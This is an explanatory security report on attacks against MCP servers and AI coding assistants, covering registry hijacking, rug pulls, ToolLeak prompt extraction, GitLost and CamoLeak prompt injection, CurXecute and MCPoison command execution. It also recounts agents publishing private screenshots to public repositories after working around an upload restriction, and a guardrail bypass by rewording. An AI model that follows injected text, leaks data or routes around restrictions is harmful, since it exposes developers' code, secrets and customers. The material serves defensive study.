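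Because models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, the danger of a ticket containing malicious instructions depends largely on what else the assistant can access in the same session. A server that only reads public issues may do little harm alone. If the developer adds one server that can read private files and another that can post messages, the session has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, even though a reviewer could reasonably have approved each server separately.

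## How a malicious server gets installed, or a trusted one turns malicious

A developer usually adds an MCP server by pasting a few lines into the assistant's configuration file. For a local server, the lines contain a command that starts the server and often downloads it first. For a remote server, they need only contain its web address. The developer can copy the lines from the server's README or from its page in a registry, an online catalogue of servers.

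### Registries and marketplaces

Some registries store the servers' files themselves, including npm and Smithery, which carries only MCP servers. Others, such as mcp.so and MCP Market, are directories that give each server's name, a description and a link to its files, which are nearly always in a public GitHub repository.

Anyone can publish a server in these registries. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined six of them and concluded that they lacked effective security checks. On mcp.so, 6.75 percent of the links to server files were dead, and about a tenth of the servers on MCP Store had no README. Registry operators who miss a dead link will probably also miss a stranger putting a different server at the same address.

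Developers can also get servers through plugin marketplaces. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a common plugin format that GitHub published on 6 August with Microsoft, OpenAI, Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) and others. One plugin can bundle MCP servers with skills, files of written instructions for the assistant. In November 2026, GitHub gave company administrators a setting that restricts Copilot to servers and skills installed through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. Companies that use this setting can review their servers and skills in one place.

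### The survey of 67,057 servers

Li and Gao collected their data in late June and early July 2025. They chose five registries from a list of 27, all of them large, open to user submissions and displaying all their servers. They also searched npm for packages with the keyword "mcp" and kept those built on a known MCP software kit. This gave them 67,057 servers, of which 52,539 came from four directories: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP. The hijacking figures cover only these four directories.

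The researchers tried every link in the directories and found 1,379 that no longer worked. For 212 of these, the owner's GitHub account no longer existed. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. A stranger can then register the name and recreate the repository with any content they choose. The directory's link works again, and the server still appears to come from its original maintainer. Li and Gao call this maintainer hijacking.

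Redirection hijacking becomes possible when a developer renames their GitHub account. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, but it also lets anyone claim the old name. If someone claims it and recreates the repository, the forwarding stops and the old address leads to the new owner's files. Li and Gao found 304 servers in this position. The number worries me less than how hard a takeover is to notice, since the link works both before and after it. People who already use the old address are exposed along with new users.

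In 139 of these cases, the developer had also submitted a server of the same name under the new account, so a user could easily choose the wrong entry.

Together, the two groups make up about 1 percent of the directories' entries. The number of separate servers may be smaller, because some entries link to the same repository. GitHub's reply does not show when an account disappeared, so some of the 212 names may still have been in the 90-day waiting period. The figures cover servers that someone could take over and do not show how many have been taken over.

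An attacker can also get into a repository with its owner's credentials. mcp.so lets developers publish a sample configuration, and its template has a space for a GitHub access token. Some developers misunderstood the template and published their own tokens. Among 5,659 configurations, Li and Gao found nine tokens, five of them still valid in July 2025. Anyone who copied a valid token could have altered the developer's server at its genuine address. mcp.so did not reply to the researchers' report, but they later found only one token, which had expired.

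A server's name is weak evidence of who made it. Developers on npm freely add "mcp" or "mcp-server" before or after a product's name. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6 percent of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Many of these similar names may be innocent, since two people can each write a server for the same product. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor classified this as a functional issue.

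The researchers also searched the four directories for poisoned tool descriptions and found very few. Their filter, which looked for phrases telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and for tags meant to draw its attention, flagged 18 servers, most of them demonstrations of the attack. Five others told the model to use another tool but showed no sign of malice. The filter would have missed Kosman's poisoned parameter name, and it could not catch a description that changed after the survey. Ordinary programming flaws were much more common. The researchers' scanner flagged 833 servers as having exploitable weaknesses, such as running a parameter as code, and a manual check of 41 of them confirmed 37.

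### A server that changes after approval

In a rug pull, the server is harmless when the developer approves it. Suppose a developer connects an assistant to a remote server that searches software documentation.

| Day | What the operator does | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers a search tool with an honest description | Reads the description, approves the server and lets the tool run automatically |
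| 2–30 | Returns useful results | A tool that works |
| 31 | Adds an instruction to the description to include a project file in every search | Nothing |
| 32 | Receives the file with the first search | The usual search results |

When the client reconnects on day 32, it does not compare the new description with the one the developer approved. Li and Gao found that Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline fetched updated descriptions without validating them. If the developer had not allowed automatic running, the client would still have asked them to approve that one search call, but not the new description.

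A local server can also change without the user noticing. Many configurations start the server with npx, a program that downloads and runs npm packages. If the configuration specifies the latest version, npx fetches whatever the maintainer published most recently.

Ordinary packages in software registries have the same problem. An attacker can take over a maintainer's account and publish a harmful update under a trusted name. A local MCP server is itself a package, so it can be attacked the same way. But each release of a package has a version number, and anyone who keeps two releases can compare their files to see what changed. Users of a remote server have no such record. Red Hat (2026) points out that what a server returns can be changed without a commit (a recorded change to the code), a review or automated tests.

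### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use, an npm package named postmark-mcp.

Postmark, a service for sending e-mail from software, says it had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. Someone else copied the official code, put it on npm under the same name and later added the malicious line. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

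The postmark-mcp package worked as promised for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. One new line of code in it added a hidden recipient to every outgoing e-mail, so that a copy went to an outside server. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change, and Koi's researchers traced it to that line. The publisher did not answer their questions but deleted the package from npm. On machines that already had the package, the server would go on copying e-mails until someone removed it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry of 26 September in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

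The server's code added the extra address after the model had written a correct call with the right recipient, so the attack did not need prompt injection. Even an approval dialog that displayed every argument in full would have shown nothing wrong. In the Invariant Labs e-mail demonstration, by contrast, the attacker's address was in the arguments, where a careful user could have found it.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails were stolen a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by an organization sending 10 to 50 e-mails a day. But ThaiCERT says the package was downloaded just over 1,643 times before its removal, so it cannot have had 1,500 downloads a week for long. Downloads are also a poor count of users, because automated systems may fetch the same package repeatedly. Koi says e-mails leaked for months, but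 only nine days passed between the malicious release and the database entry.

Postmark says the package was stealing users' e-mails and describes the early versions as a way to build trust. Koi leaves open whether the publisher planned the theft from the start or decided on it later. Either way, a reviewer who inspected the version before 1.0.16 would have found no backdoor.

### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can guard against rug pulls by pinning each plugin to a version that someone has reviewed. It records the version's Git commit hash, which identifies one exact snapshot of the code. The assistant should then install that snapshot even if the plugin's owner publishes a newer version.

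On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* described a way around pinning in four assistants: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The assistants requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they received. Some code hosts let the owner of a Git repository give a branch (a separate line of development) a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. When a name matches both a branch and a snapshot, Git uses the branch (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). An owner could therefore name a branch after the pinned hash and put different code in it. The assistant would install that code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI retrieved the snapshot slightly differently, but a branch with another special name could defeat that method too.

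The attacker has to control the plugin's repository. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, Digital Matters, 2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. The attack doesn't require a malicious marketplace. It also notes that if the assistant updates plugins automatically, the new code runs with the developer's rights without the developer clicking anything.

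To fix the flaw, the assistant only needs to compare the fetched code's hash with the pinned one and stop if they differ. AIR Security reported the flaw to all four vendors in June 2026.

| Assistant | Fix as of late September 2026 | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes do not mention the fix; Anthropic confirmed it to AIR Security |
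| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0; AIR Security verified the fix on 12 August | Changelog lists the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry found for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors. Developers who rely on release notes to decide when to update would not have known that the new version of Claude Code fixed a serious vulnerability. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes to a repository's branches.

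Far fewer agents may have been open to attack than the millions in AIR Security's headline. The company says a marketplace could block the branch trick by allowing only code hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. So plugins on GitHub were protected from the trick in every assistant except Gemini CLI. Of the servers in Li and Gao's four directories, 99 percent were on GitHub. If plugins follow the same pattern, an attacker could have replaced few of them in the other three assistants. AIR Security presents Plugin4Shell as a flaw its researchers discovered, not as an attack they caught, and the company sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected.

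In AIR Security's earlier work on skills, its researchers built a malicious skill that did reach real users. By their account, it spread until they controlled more than 26,000 agents. The company also reports that 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, were hijacked through takeovers of the repositories behind them. Its summary does not make clear whether researchers or criminals carried out those takeovers, so the figure cannot be treated as a count of crime victims.

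Even a working pin covers only the files in the plugin. If one of those files contains the address of a remote MCP server, the pin keeps the address the same, but the server's operator can still change the tools the server provides.

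## How private code and secrets leave the company

An attacker who gets an assistant to open a private file still needs the contents to reach a place where the attacker can read them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) therefore lists three conditions for a leak: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

A coding assistant meets two of these conditions on most working days, because it reads the company's code and also reads issues, web pages and package documentation. The ways data can leave are easier to overlook. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link for the user to click, and considers the possibilities almost limitless. MCP makes this worse by encouraging people to combine tools from different makers.

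Removing any one condition stops the leak. Course slides from UT Austin advise developers to count the conditions before the assistant starts work, rather than when a permission dialog appears. Often the task itself makes one condition unavoidable. For example, an assistant reviewing a stranger's pull request (a proposed change to the code) has to read untrusted text, so the developer has to run it where it can't read secrets or without network access.

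Counting the conditions can mislead in two ways. A malicious MCP server meets two of them by itself, because the attacker writes its tool descriptions and receives the arguments the assistant sends to its tools. Data can also leave through services the company uses every day. For example, a network filter that lets the assistant work on private GitHub repositories may also let it post to public ones.

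### Tool arguments

The poisoned addition tool received an SSH key as an argument. Xie and colleagues studied this exit systematically, using the assistant's own system prompt as the text to steal, and called the attack ToolLeak. If *C* is the confidential part of the context and *t<sub>mal</sub>* is a tool the attacker controls, the data flows like this:

*C* → *args<sub>mal</sub>* → *t<sub>mal</sub>*(*args<sub>mal</sub>*)

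The attack works only if five conditions all hold:

1. The confidential text is in the context when the model writes the arguments.
2. The attacker has got the victim to connect to the malicious tool and controls its description.
3. At least one required parameter has room for useful text.
4. The attacker can see the arguments, for example by running the server.
5. The assistant does not reliably remove confidential text from the arguments before sending them.

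This list contains Willison's three conditions and adds two points where a client could intervene. The client could treat tools as suspicious if they require free text they don't need, or it could filter outgoing data. Filtering is difficult because legitimate calls also contain private material. For example, a developer who asks the assistant to look up an error message wants it to send that message, which may include a line of the company's code.

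Models usually refuse when a user asks them in conversation to repeat their system prompt, because vendors train them to. ToolLeak instead uses a tool with a required parameter labelled as the system prompt, and the model fills it in much as it would fill in a city for a weather tool. Xie and colleagues call this a "mode gap", meaning that the model is less likely to withhold information when it fills in tool parameters than when it writes a reply. Kosman's and Pearcy's experiments with parameter names fit the same explanation.

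The researchers first tested ToolLeak on simulated assistants. They gave five models system prompts that other people had extracted and published, and ran each attack ten times for every combination of prompt and model. They then compared the stolen text with the published prompt using semantic similarity and edit distance. Semantic similarity represents each text as a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so texts with the same meaning score close to 1. Edit distance measures differences in wording, so a lower score means a closer copy.

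| Simulated assistant | Similarity: ToolLeak | Similarity: best older method | Edit distance: ToolLeak | Edit distance: best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0.958 | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.688 |
| Cursor | 0.949 | 0.665 | 0.375 | 0.762 |
| Windsurf | 0.923 | 0.691 | 0.509 | 0.737 |
| Trae | 0.921 | 0.619 | 0.466 | 0.935 |
| Copilot | 0.898 | 0.617 | 0.512 | 0.920 |
| Claude Code | 0.891 | 0.552 | 0.647 | 0.655 |

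The older methods often produced only a refusal or a few paraphrased fragments of the prompt, which still scored well above zero because they were about the same subject. A similarity of 0.6 therefore does not mean that an older method recovered 60 percent of the prompt, and ToolLeak's lead is larger than it looks. ToolLeak's copies were still far from exact. For Claude Code, it captured much more of the meaning than the older methods but hardly more of the wording.

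The second test used real products, in 25 pairings of an assistant with a model, all from late 2025. Only the vendors have the true prompts, so the researchers measured ToolLeak against everything that all the methods had found between them:

pseudo-recall = |*P*<sub>ToolLeak</sub>| / |*P*<sub>all methods</sub>|

Here *P* is a set of distinct sentences, and each method was judged on its best attempt out of ten. ToolLeak had the best result in 18 of the 25 pairings, often scoring 1.00 or close to it while the older methods scored zero. A score of 1.00 means that ToolLeak found every sentence that any other method found, which may be less than the whole prompt.

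In five of the other seven pairings, no method extracted anything, and four of those five used GPT-5. Older methods beat ToolLeak in the remaining two, both of which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of these, Copilot, the best older method scored 0.87 and ToolLeak scored 0.13. Xie and colleagues think Gemini filters its tool arguments more strictly than its chat replies, which would be the reverse of the usual gap. But ToolLeak scored 1.00 with both GPT-5 and Gemini in Cline, so the assistant matters as well as the model.

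All of this text belonged to the vendors. The researchers installed each assistant on their own machines, connected their own tool and asked the assistant to use it. Every copy of a product has the same system prompt, so an attacker can do this as often as necessary without involving a customer. Stealing a customer's code is harder. The attacker has to get the tool connected to the customer's assistant, and the code has to be in the context when the model calls the tool, unless the tool's description can first get the model to open the file. The attacker also can't retry at will and has to wait for the customer to use the assistant.

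ToolLeak shows that a model that refuses to reveal something in conversation may still put it in a tool call's arguments. Code might be easier to extract this way than a system prompt, because vendors train models to protect the prompt, but users often want the model to pass some of their code to a tool. The SSH key in the Invariant Labs test and the earlier tool results in Pearcy's test both leaked through tool arguments, so the method clearly works for customers' data. The similarity scores don't show how often it would work for source code.

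### Publishing through an approved tool

An attacker who doesn't run a server can have the assistant publish the data instead. GitHub works well for this because the same account can often access both private and public repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, demonstrated the attack with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers connected the server to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, and set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The attack went as follows:

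1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository. It reads like a suggestion for giving the project's author more recognition, and it asks for a profile of the author based on all the author's repositories.
2. The owner asks the assistant to look at the open issues.
3. The assistant fetches the issues through the MCP server, and the attacker's text enters the context as part of a tool result.
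4. The model follows the suggestion and reads the private repositories. The server allows this because it acts with the owner's access.
5. The model writes what it found into a file and opens a pull request in the public repository.
6. The attacker reads the pull request, as anyone else could.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The demonstration took no source code, but the assistant could have read a source file just as easily in the fourth step.

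According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, everything in the attack works as designed. Invariant Labs says GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server. The owner is entitled to make each request, and the harm comes from the order in which the assistant makes them. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that GitHub's server meets all three conditions for a leak by itself.

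Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful owner could have noticed private details being sent to a public repository. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass adds that checking every call is a burden when there are many, and that confirmation protects only users who read all the details.

Invariant Labs suggests limiting an assistant to one repository per session. DevClass reports a proposal to show the assistant only text from people who have permission to change the repository. This would have blocked the malicious issue, but it would also have kept the assistant from seeing every bug report written by an ordinary user.

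#### GitLost

In the GitHub demonstration, the attacker had to wait for the owner to ask about the issues. Levi's *GitLost*, published by Noma Security on 6 July 2026, describes a version that runs without a user prompting the agent. It targets GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature launched earlier that year. A team writes instructions in ordinary language, and an agent based on Claude or GitHub Copilot carries them out whenever a certain event happens in the repository.

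The workflow in Levi's attack started when somebody or an automatic rule assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It also had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Levi used one item in the issue's list to ask what the README file in a private repository contained. After an automatic rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment.

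GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying variations of the request. When he added one ordinary connecting word, the model reworded its answer instead of refusing. An attacker who can open issues can also keep trying variations, although each attempt leaves a public trace.

GitHub's *Under the hood* had already warned in March 2026 that a deceived agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. To limit the damage, GitHub ran the agent in a container behind a firewall and made it reach MCP servers through a trusted gateway. Neither measure helps much when the workflow is meant to post comments, because the stolen text leaves by the same route as legitimate replies.

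Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too much access and a guardrail that an attacker could get around with the right wording. That seems right, since an agent that answers questions from the public has no obvious need to read private repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that restricts an agent to named repositories, or to public ones only. With that setting, the agent in Levi's test could not have fetched the private README, whatever text the issue contained.

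Noma reported the problem to GitHub before publishing, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. GitHub did not release a code fix. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had not added it or answered questions from The Register.

There is no sign that criminals have used GitLost. Levi tested it in repositories set up for the purpose, and Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, knew of no real attack as of 7 September. But attackers are trying the general method. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories against AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but the model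 reads as part of the issue's raw text.

### Links and images

Data can also leave through the assistant's answer to the user. The model can write a link or an image address that points to an attacker's web server and contains a stolen key. The server receives the key when the user's browser requests that address. The user has to click a link for this to happen, but browsers usually load images automatically.

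This method is older than MCP. In 2024, a researcher used it against Copilot Chat in VS Code. Willison explains in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that any chat program has this weakness if it reads both private and untrusted text and displays images. GitHub fixed Copilot Chat by stopping it from referring to images on untrusted domains.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got around a similar restriction in Copilot Chat on GitHub's website in June 2025. The attack used instructions placed in a pull request's description as a hidden comment, an official GitHub feature that keeps text off the displayed page. When another user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, the hidden instructions entered Copilot's context. Copilot worked with that user's permissions, so it could read private repositories that the attacker couldn't.

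In the simplest version of the attack, Copilot encoded private text in a link that the user had to click. An image would need no click, but GitHub's pages load images only from GitHub's own addresses. When someone includes an outside picture in a README, GitHub gives it a cryptographically signed address on a proxy called Camo, which rejects addresses without a valid signature. Copilot cannot produce these signatures, so it should not have been able to put stolen text into an image address.

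The researcher avoided the need for new signatures by obtaining a signed address for each letter and symbol in advance, since GitHub would sign the address of any picture submitted to it. Each address led to an invisible picture on the researcher's server. The hidden instructions included the list of addresses and had Copilot spell out the private text in pictures. As the victim's browser loaded them, the requests reached the researcher's server one character at a time. The signatures didn't prevent the leak because every address was properly signed and the message was carried by their order.

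The researcher used this method to steal the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the victim's entire codebase for cloud access keys and sent out the result. Legit Security rated the Copilot vulnerability 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

GitHub fixed the flaw by turning off images in Copilot Chat, and told Legit Security that the fix was in place by 14 August 2025. Press coverage collected in the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates from 8 October, so users were protected for nearly two months before the method became widely known. The fix does not cover links, which still need a click.

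CamoLeak didn't involve an MCP server, but an assistant that uses MCP can leak data the same way if it loads outside images when displaying the model's answers. Anyone monitoring only the tool calls would see the assistant reading private files, which is routine, but would not see the data leave.

Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this type that researchers found in their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The model remained as easy to deceive as before. This approach works when one company controls both the assistant and those routes, but it does not protect a developer who combines tools from several makers, since no maker is responsible for the combination.

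### Leaks without an attacker

Assistants have also published private material when nobody was trying to steal it. In September 2026, researchers at Glow Labs reported that assistants used by developers at more than 300 organizations had posted more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. They named the problem PixelLeak. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the organizations included one of the world's largest technology companies and a leading AI lab, neither of which Glow Labs identified.

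The leaks began when a developer asked the assistant to change a user interface and show that the change worked. GitHub accepted image uploads to pull requests only through a browser, but the assistants worked from the command line, so some of them uploaded the images to a new public repository and linked to them for reviewers in the private pull request. The developer got the requested images and may not have noticed where they were stored.

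Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The assistant could not attach the screenshots, so it concluded that it had to host them elsewhere and created a new public repository. It worked around a restriction to complete the task, as Cursor's agent did with its sandbox.

Some of the images were sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an assistant published screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow Labs contacted the manufacturer. Images from a financial firm exposed its treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

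The practice could also spread within a company. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill, and within a week they had uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Some showed features weeks or months from release. About a third of the affected organizations had developers using gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review.

Companies had little chance of noticing the leaks because in 93 percent of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username. Checks limited to the company's own GitHub organization miss these repositories (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*). Tools that look for leaked passwords would not have helped either, because they read text, not pictures.

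This leak involved only two of Willison's conditions, private data and a way to send it out. A model that resisted every prompt injection could still have published the screenshots. To prevent this kind of leak, a company has to control what the assistant may make public, whatever the cause.

Passwords and keys also leak through ordinary commits. The security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). This total includes commits made without AI. Commits made with AI tools, notably Claude Code, leaked secrets at about twice the rate of commits by people working alone. It is unclear how much of this difference the assistants cause, since people who rely on them may have less experience or may build more software that needs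 keys.

An assistant's own files can also become public. Legit Security checked all 154,420 extensions in the VS Code Marketplace and found that almost 1 in 100 included Claude Code's local settings file.

### What each kind of loss costs

A stolen key is the easiest loss to repair because the company can cancel it and issue a new one. But the company has to discover the theft first. A malicious pull request or comment stays in public view, where someone may find it, whereas the victim could not see the images used in CamoLeak. Cancelling the key also does not undo anything the thief has already done with it, such as copying data or creating other ways in.

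Information about an unpublished security flaw is dangerous for as long as the flaw exists. If the company learns of the leak, it can release a fix quickly, but customers who are slow to update remain exposed.

A company cannot take back source code once it has leaked. Deleting a public repository removes the original but not the copies that other people have made. An attacker can search the code for weaknesses for as long as they like, and a competitor can learn how the product works. The company can replace any keys it finds in the code and fix the flaws it knows about, but it cannot make the design secret again. The harm depends on the code. The code for a routine web form may be worth little to anyone else, while a leak of an unreleased product's code may erase much of its lead over competitors.

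Records about people and customers are just as permanent, and the person harmed is often not the one who used the assistant. The manufacturer can take down its screenshots of a utility company's bills, but the utility company can't change the billing history they exposed.

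## How a poisoned tool or project file leads to commands on the developer's machine

Remote code execution means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. An attacker who can do this on a developer's machine no longer needs the assistant to send anything out. The commands run under the developer's account, so they can copy source code and keys, alter files, or install a program that keeps running after the assistant closes.

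Injected text can lead to a command in two ways. The model can call the assistant's shell tool with the attacker's command. Alternatively, the model can use its file tool to change a configuration file, and another program later reads the file and runs the commands in it. A person with access to the project can also make that change without involving the model. This second route doesn't use the shell tool, so an approval prompt that guards only shell commands never appears.

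### Commands through the assistant's shell

The two-channel attack by Xie and colleagues took the first route, using a malicious tool's result to instruct the model to run a command. An attacker can do the same without running a server. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how Tenet Threat Labs demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Tenet's researchers wrote fake error reports that could trick assistants into running commands on the developer's machine. They needed neither a stolen password nor direct access to the company's network. An assistant investigating an error often has to run something to reproduce or fix it, so a command in an error report does not look unusual.

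The AI Now Institute, a research organization, hid instructions in the source code of a software library. The exploit works when a developer asks the assistant to check someone else's library for security problems, a sensible precaution before using it. It caused commands to run on the developer's machine in tests of Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5. The institute used no MCP server, plugin or configuration file. It kept both products in their standard set-up and ran them in "auto-mode" and "auto-review", which skip many approval prompts.

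Codex also has a non-interactive mode for unattended tasks. Waizman (2026) found in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* that, in this mode, Codex carried out instructions in a project's rules file, AGENTS.md, before starting on the user's request. An attacker can add a malicious instruction to this file in a public repository and wait for someone to run Codex there.

A client can at least intercept an attack on this route, because the command has to pass through the shell tool. The client can ask the developer before running the command, or refuse to run it.

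### Why a server entry is a command

Each local server's entry in Cursor's configuration file has a name, a command and an optional list of arguments, according to *CVE-2025-54136*, a report by the security company Check Point (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). Cursor starts the server by running that command.

The client has to run the command to find out whether it starts an MCP server. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, showed this with Claude Code by registering the computer's calculator as a server. The calculator opened even though it cannot process MCP messages. An attacker would register something less visible, such as a reverse shell, which connects to the attacker's machine and waits for commands.

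An assistant that is allowed to write to this file can therefore run commands. Assistants have often asked before running a shell command but edited files in the project without asking.

Some configuration files are in the user's home folder and apply to every project. Others are in the project's folder so that a team can share them through Git. Anyone who can change the repository can change these project files, and a developer who downloads a stranger's project also gets the stranger's configuration entries.

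### CurXecute

In July 2025, Aim Labs found that a single Slack message could make Cursor run a command. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, named the flaw CurXecute. Its official number is CVE-2025-54135, from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attack went as follows:

1. The developer connects Cursor to Slack, the workplace chat service, through an ordinary MCP server.
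2. The attacker posts a message in a public channel. It contains instructions to "improve" Cursor's MCP configuration.
3. The developer asks Cursor to summarize recent messages, and the attacker's text enters the context as part of a tool result.
4. The model suggests an edit that adds a new server entry containing the attacker's command.
5. Cursor saves the edit and immediately starts the supposed server, before the developer can accept or reject the suggestion.

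In the test the command only created an empty file. It could have been any command the developer's account is allowed to run.

The flaw came from two convenience features. Cursor wrote suggested edits to disk immediately so that the developer could see them in place, and it started new servers as soon as they appeared in the file. Even if the developer found an edit suspicious and rejected it, the command had already run.

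NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the gap a little differently. By its account, Cursor let the assistant write files in the project folder without approval. Editing an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, usually used for settings) did require approval, but creating a new one did not. A project was therefore open to the attack only if it had no MCP configuration file yet. In Abu's example, the assistant edited the file in the user's home folder, and the edit took effect before the developer had approved or rejected it.

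The sources also disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Abu says version 1.3 was safe, but NVD lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum for anyone checking an old installation. SecurityWeek and Abu give a severity of 8.6 out of 10, and the security company Tenable gives 8.5 on an older version of the scale. Tenable says no attacker used the flaw before its disclosure.

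Cursor's next attempt to protect the file also failed. Its check was case-sensitive, but the file systems on most Windows and Mac computers ignore case. An injected instruction could write the configuration file's name with different capitals, get past the check and still change the file. Mondoo lists this as a separate flaw, CVE-2025-59944, which Cursor fixed in version 1.7.

### MCPoison

Charikov and colleagues found a second weakness in Cursor that month, and it did not depend on the model. They called it MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136).

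The first time a project's server entry appeared, Cursor asked the developer to approve it and stored the approval under the entry's name. An attacker who could write to a shared repository could first add an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text, and wait for a colleague to open the project and approve it. The attacker could then replace the command but keep the name. The new command would run without a prompt when the colleague next fetched the changes or reopened Cursor. It would run again every time the project opened, so the attacker would get back in even if the first connection dropped. The researchers confirmed this with a reverse shell.

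MCPoison resembles a rug pull, but the change is in the developer's own copy of the project rather than on a remote server. It is also somewhat like Plugin4Shell, where assistants trusted a version label without checking the files it referred to.

The attack requires write access, which most strangers don't have but a colleague, or someone who has stolen a colleague's account, could. A maintainer may also merge an outsider's change without looking closely at a settings file. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.2, lower than CurXecute's.

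Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even one added space, triggered a new approval prompt. GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected.

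The new prompt only protects against changes to the entry, which may not be enough. In the researchers' test, the entry's command started a script file that contained the reverse shell. If a developer approves an entry that starts a script stored in the project, an attacker can later rewrite the script without changing the entry, and the prompt would presumably not appear. An entry that fetches the latest version of an npm package has the same weakness, because the package can change while the entry stays the same.

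Other command-line tools had similar gaps. Check Point Research found that Codex's command-line tool trusted a configuration file based on its location and ignored its contents, so an attacker could replace a harmless entry with a malicious one. Check Point also noted that some companies run Codex on the automated machines that build their software, where a malicious entry could contaminate the finished product. *CVE-2025-64109* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that a test version of Cursor's command-line tool started a downloaded project's server as soon as the developer opened the project, without asking for approval even the first time.

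### Settings files in Claude Code

Claude Code also reads settings from the project folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu examined what a stranger's repository could control through these settings and found three ways to attack a developer who opened it.

The first used hooks, which are shell commands that Claude Code runs at fixed moments, for example to format code after each edit. A team can define hooks in the project's settings. The researchers defined one that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code, it showed a dialog to confirm that they trusted the folder, with a note that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, expecting to be asked again before anything ran, but the calculator opened immediately. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a more explicit warning.

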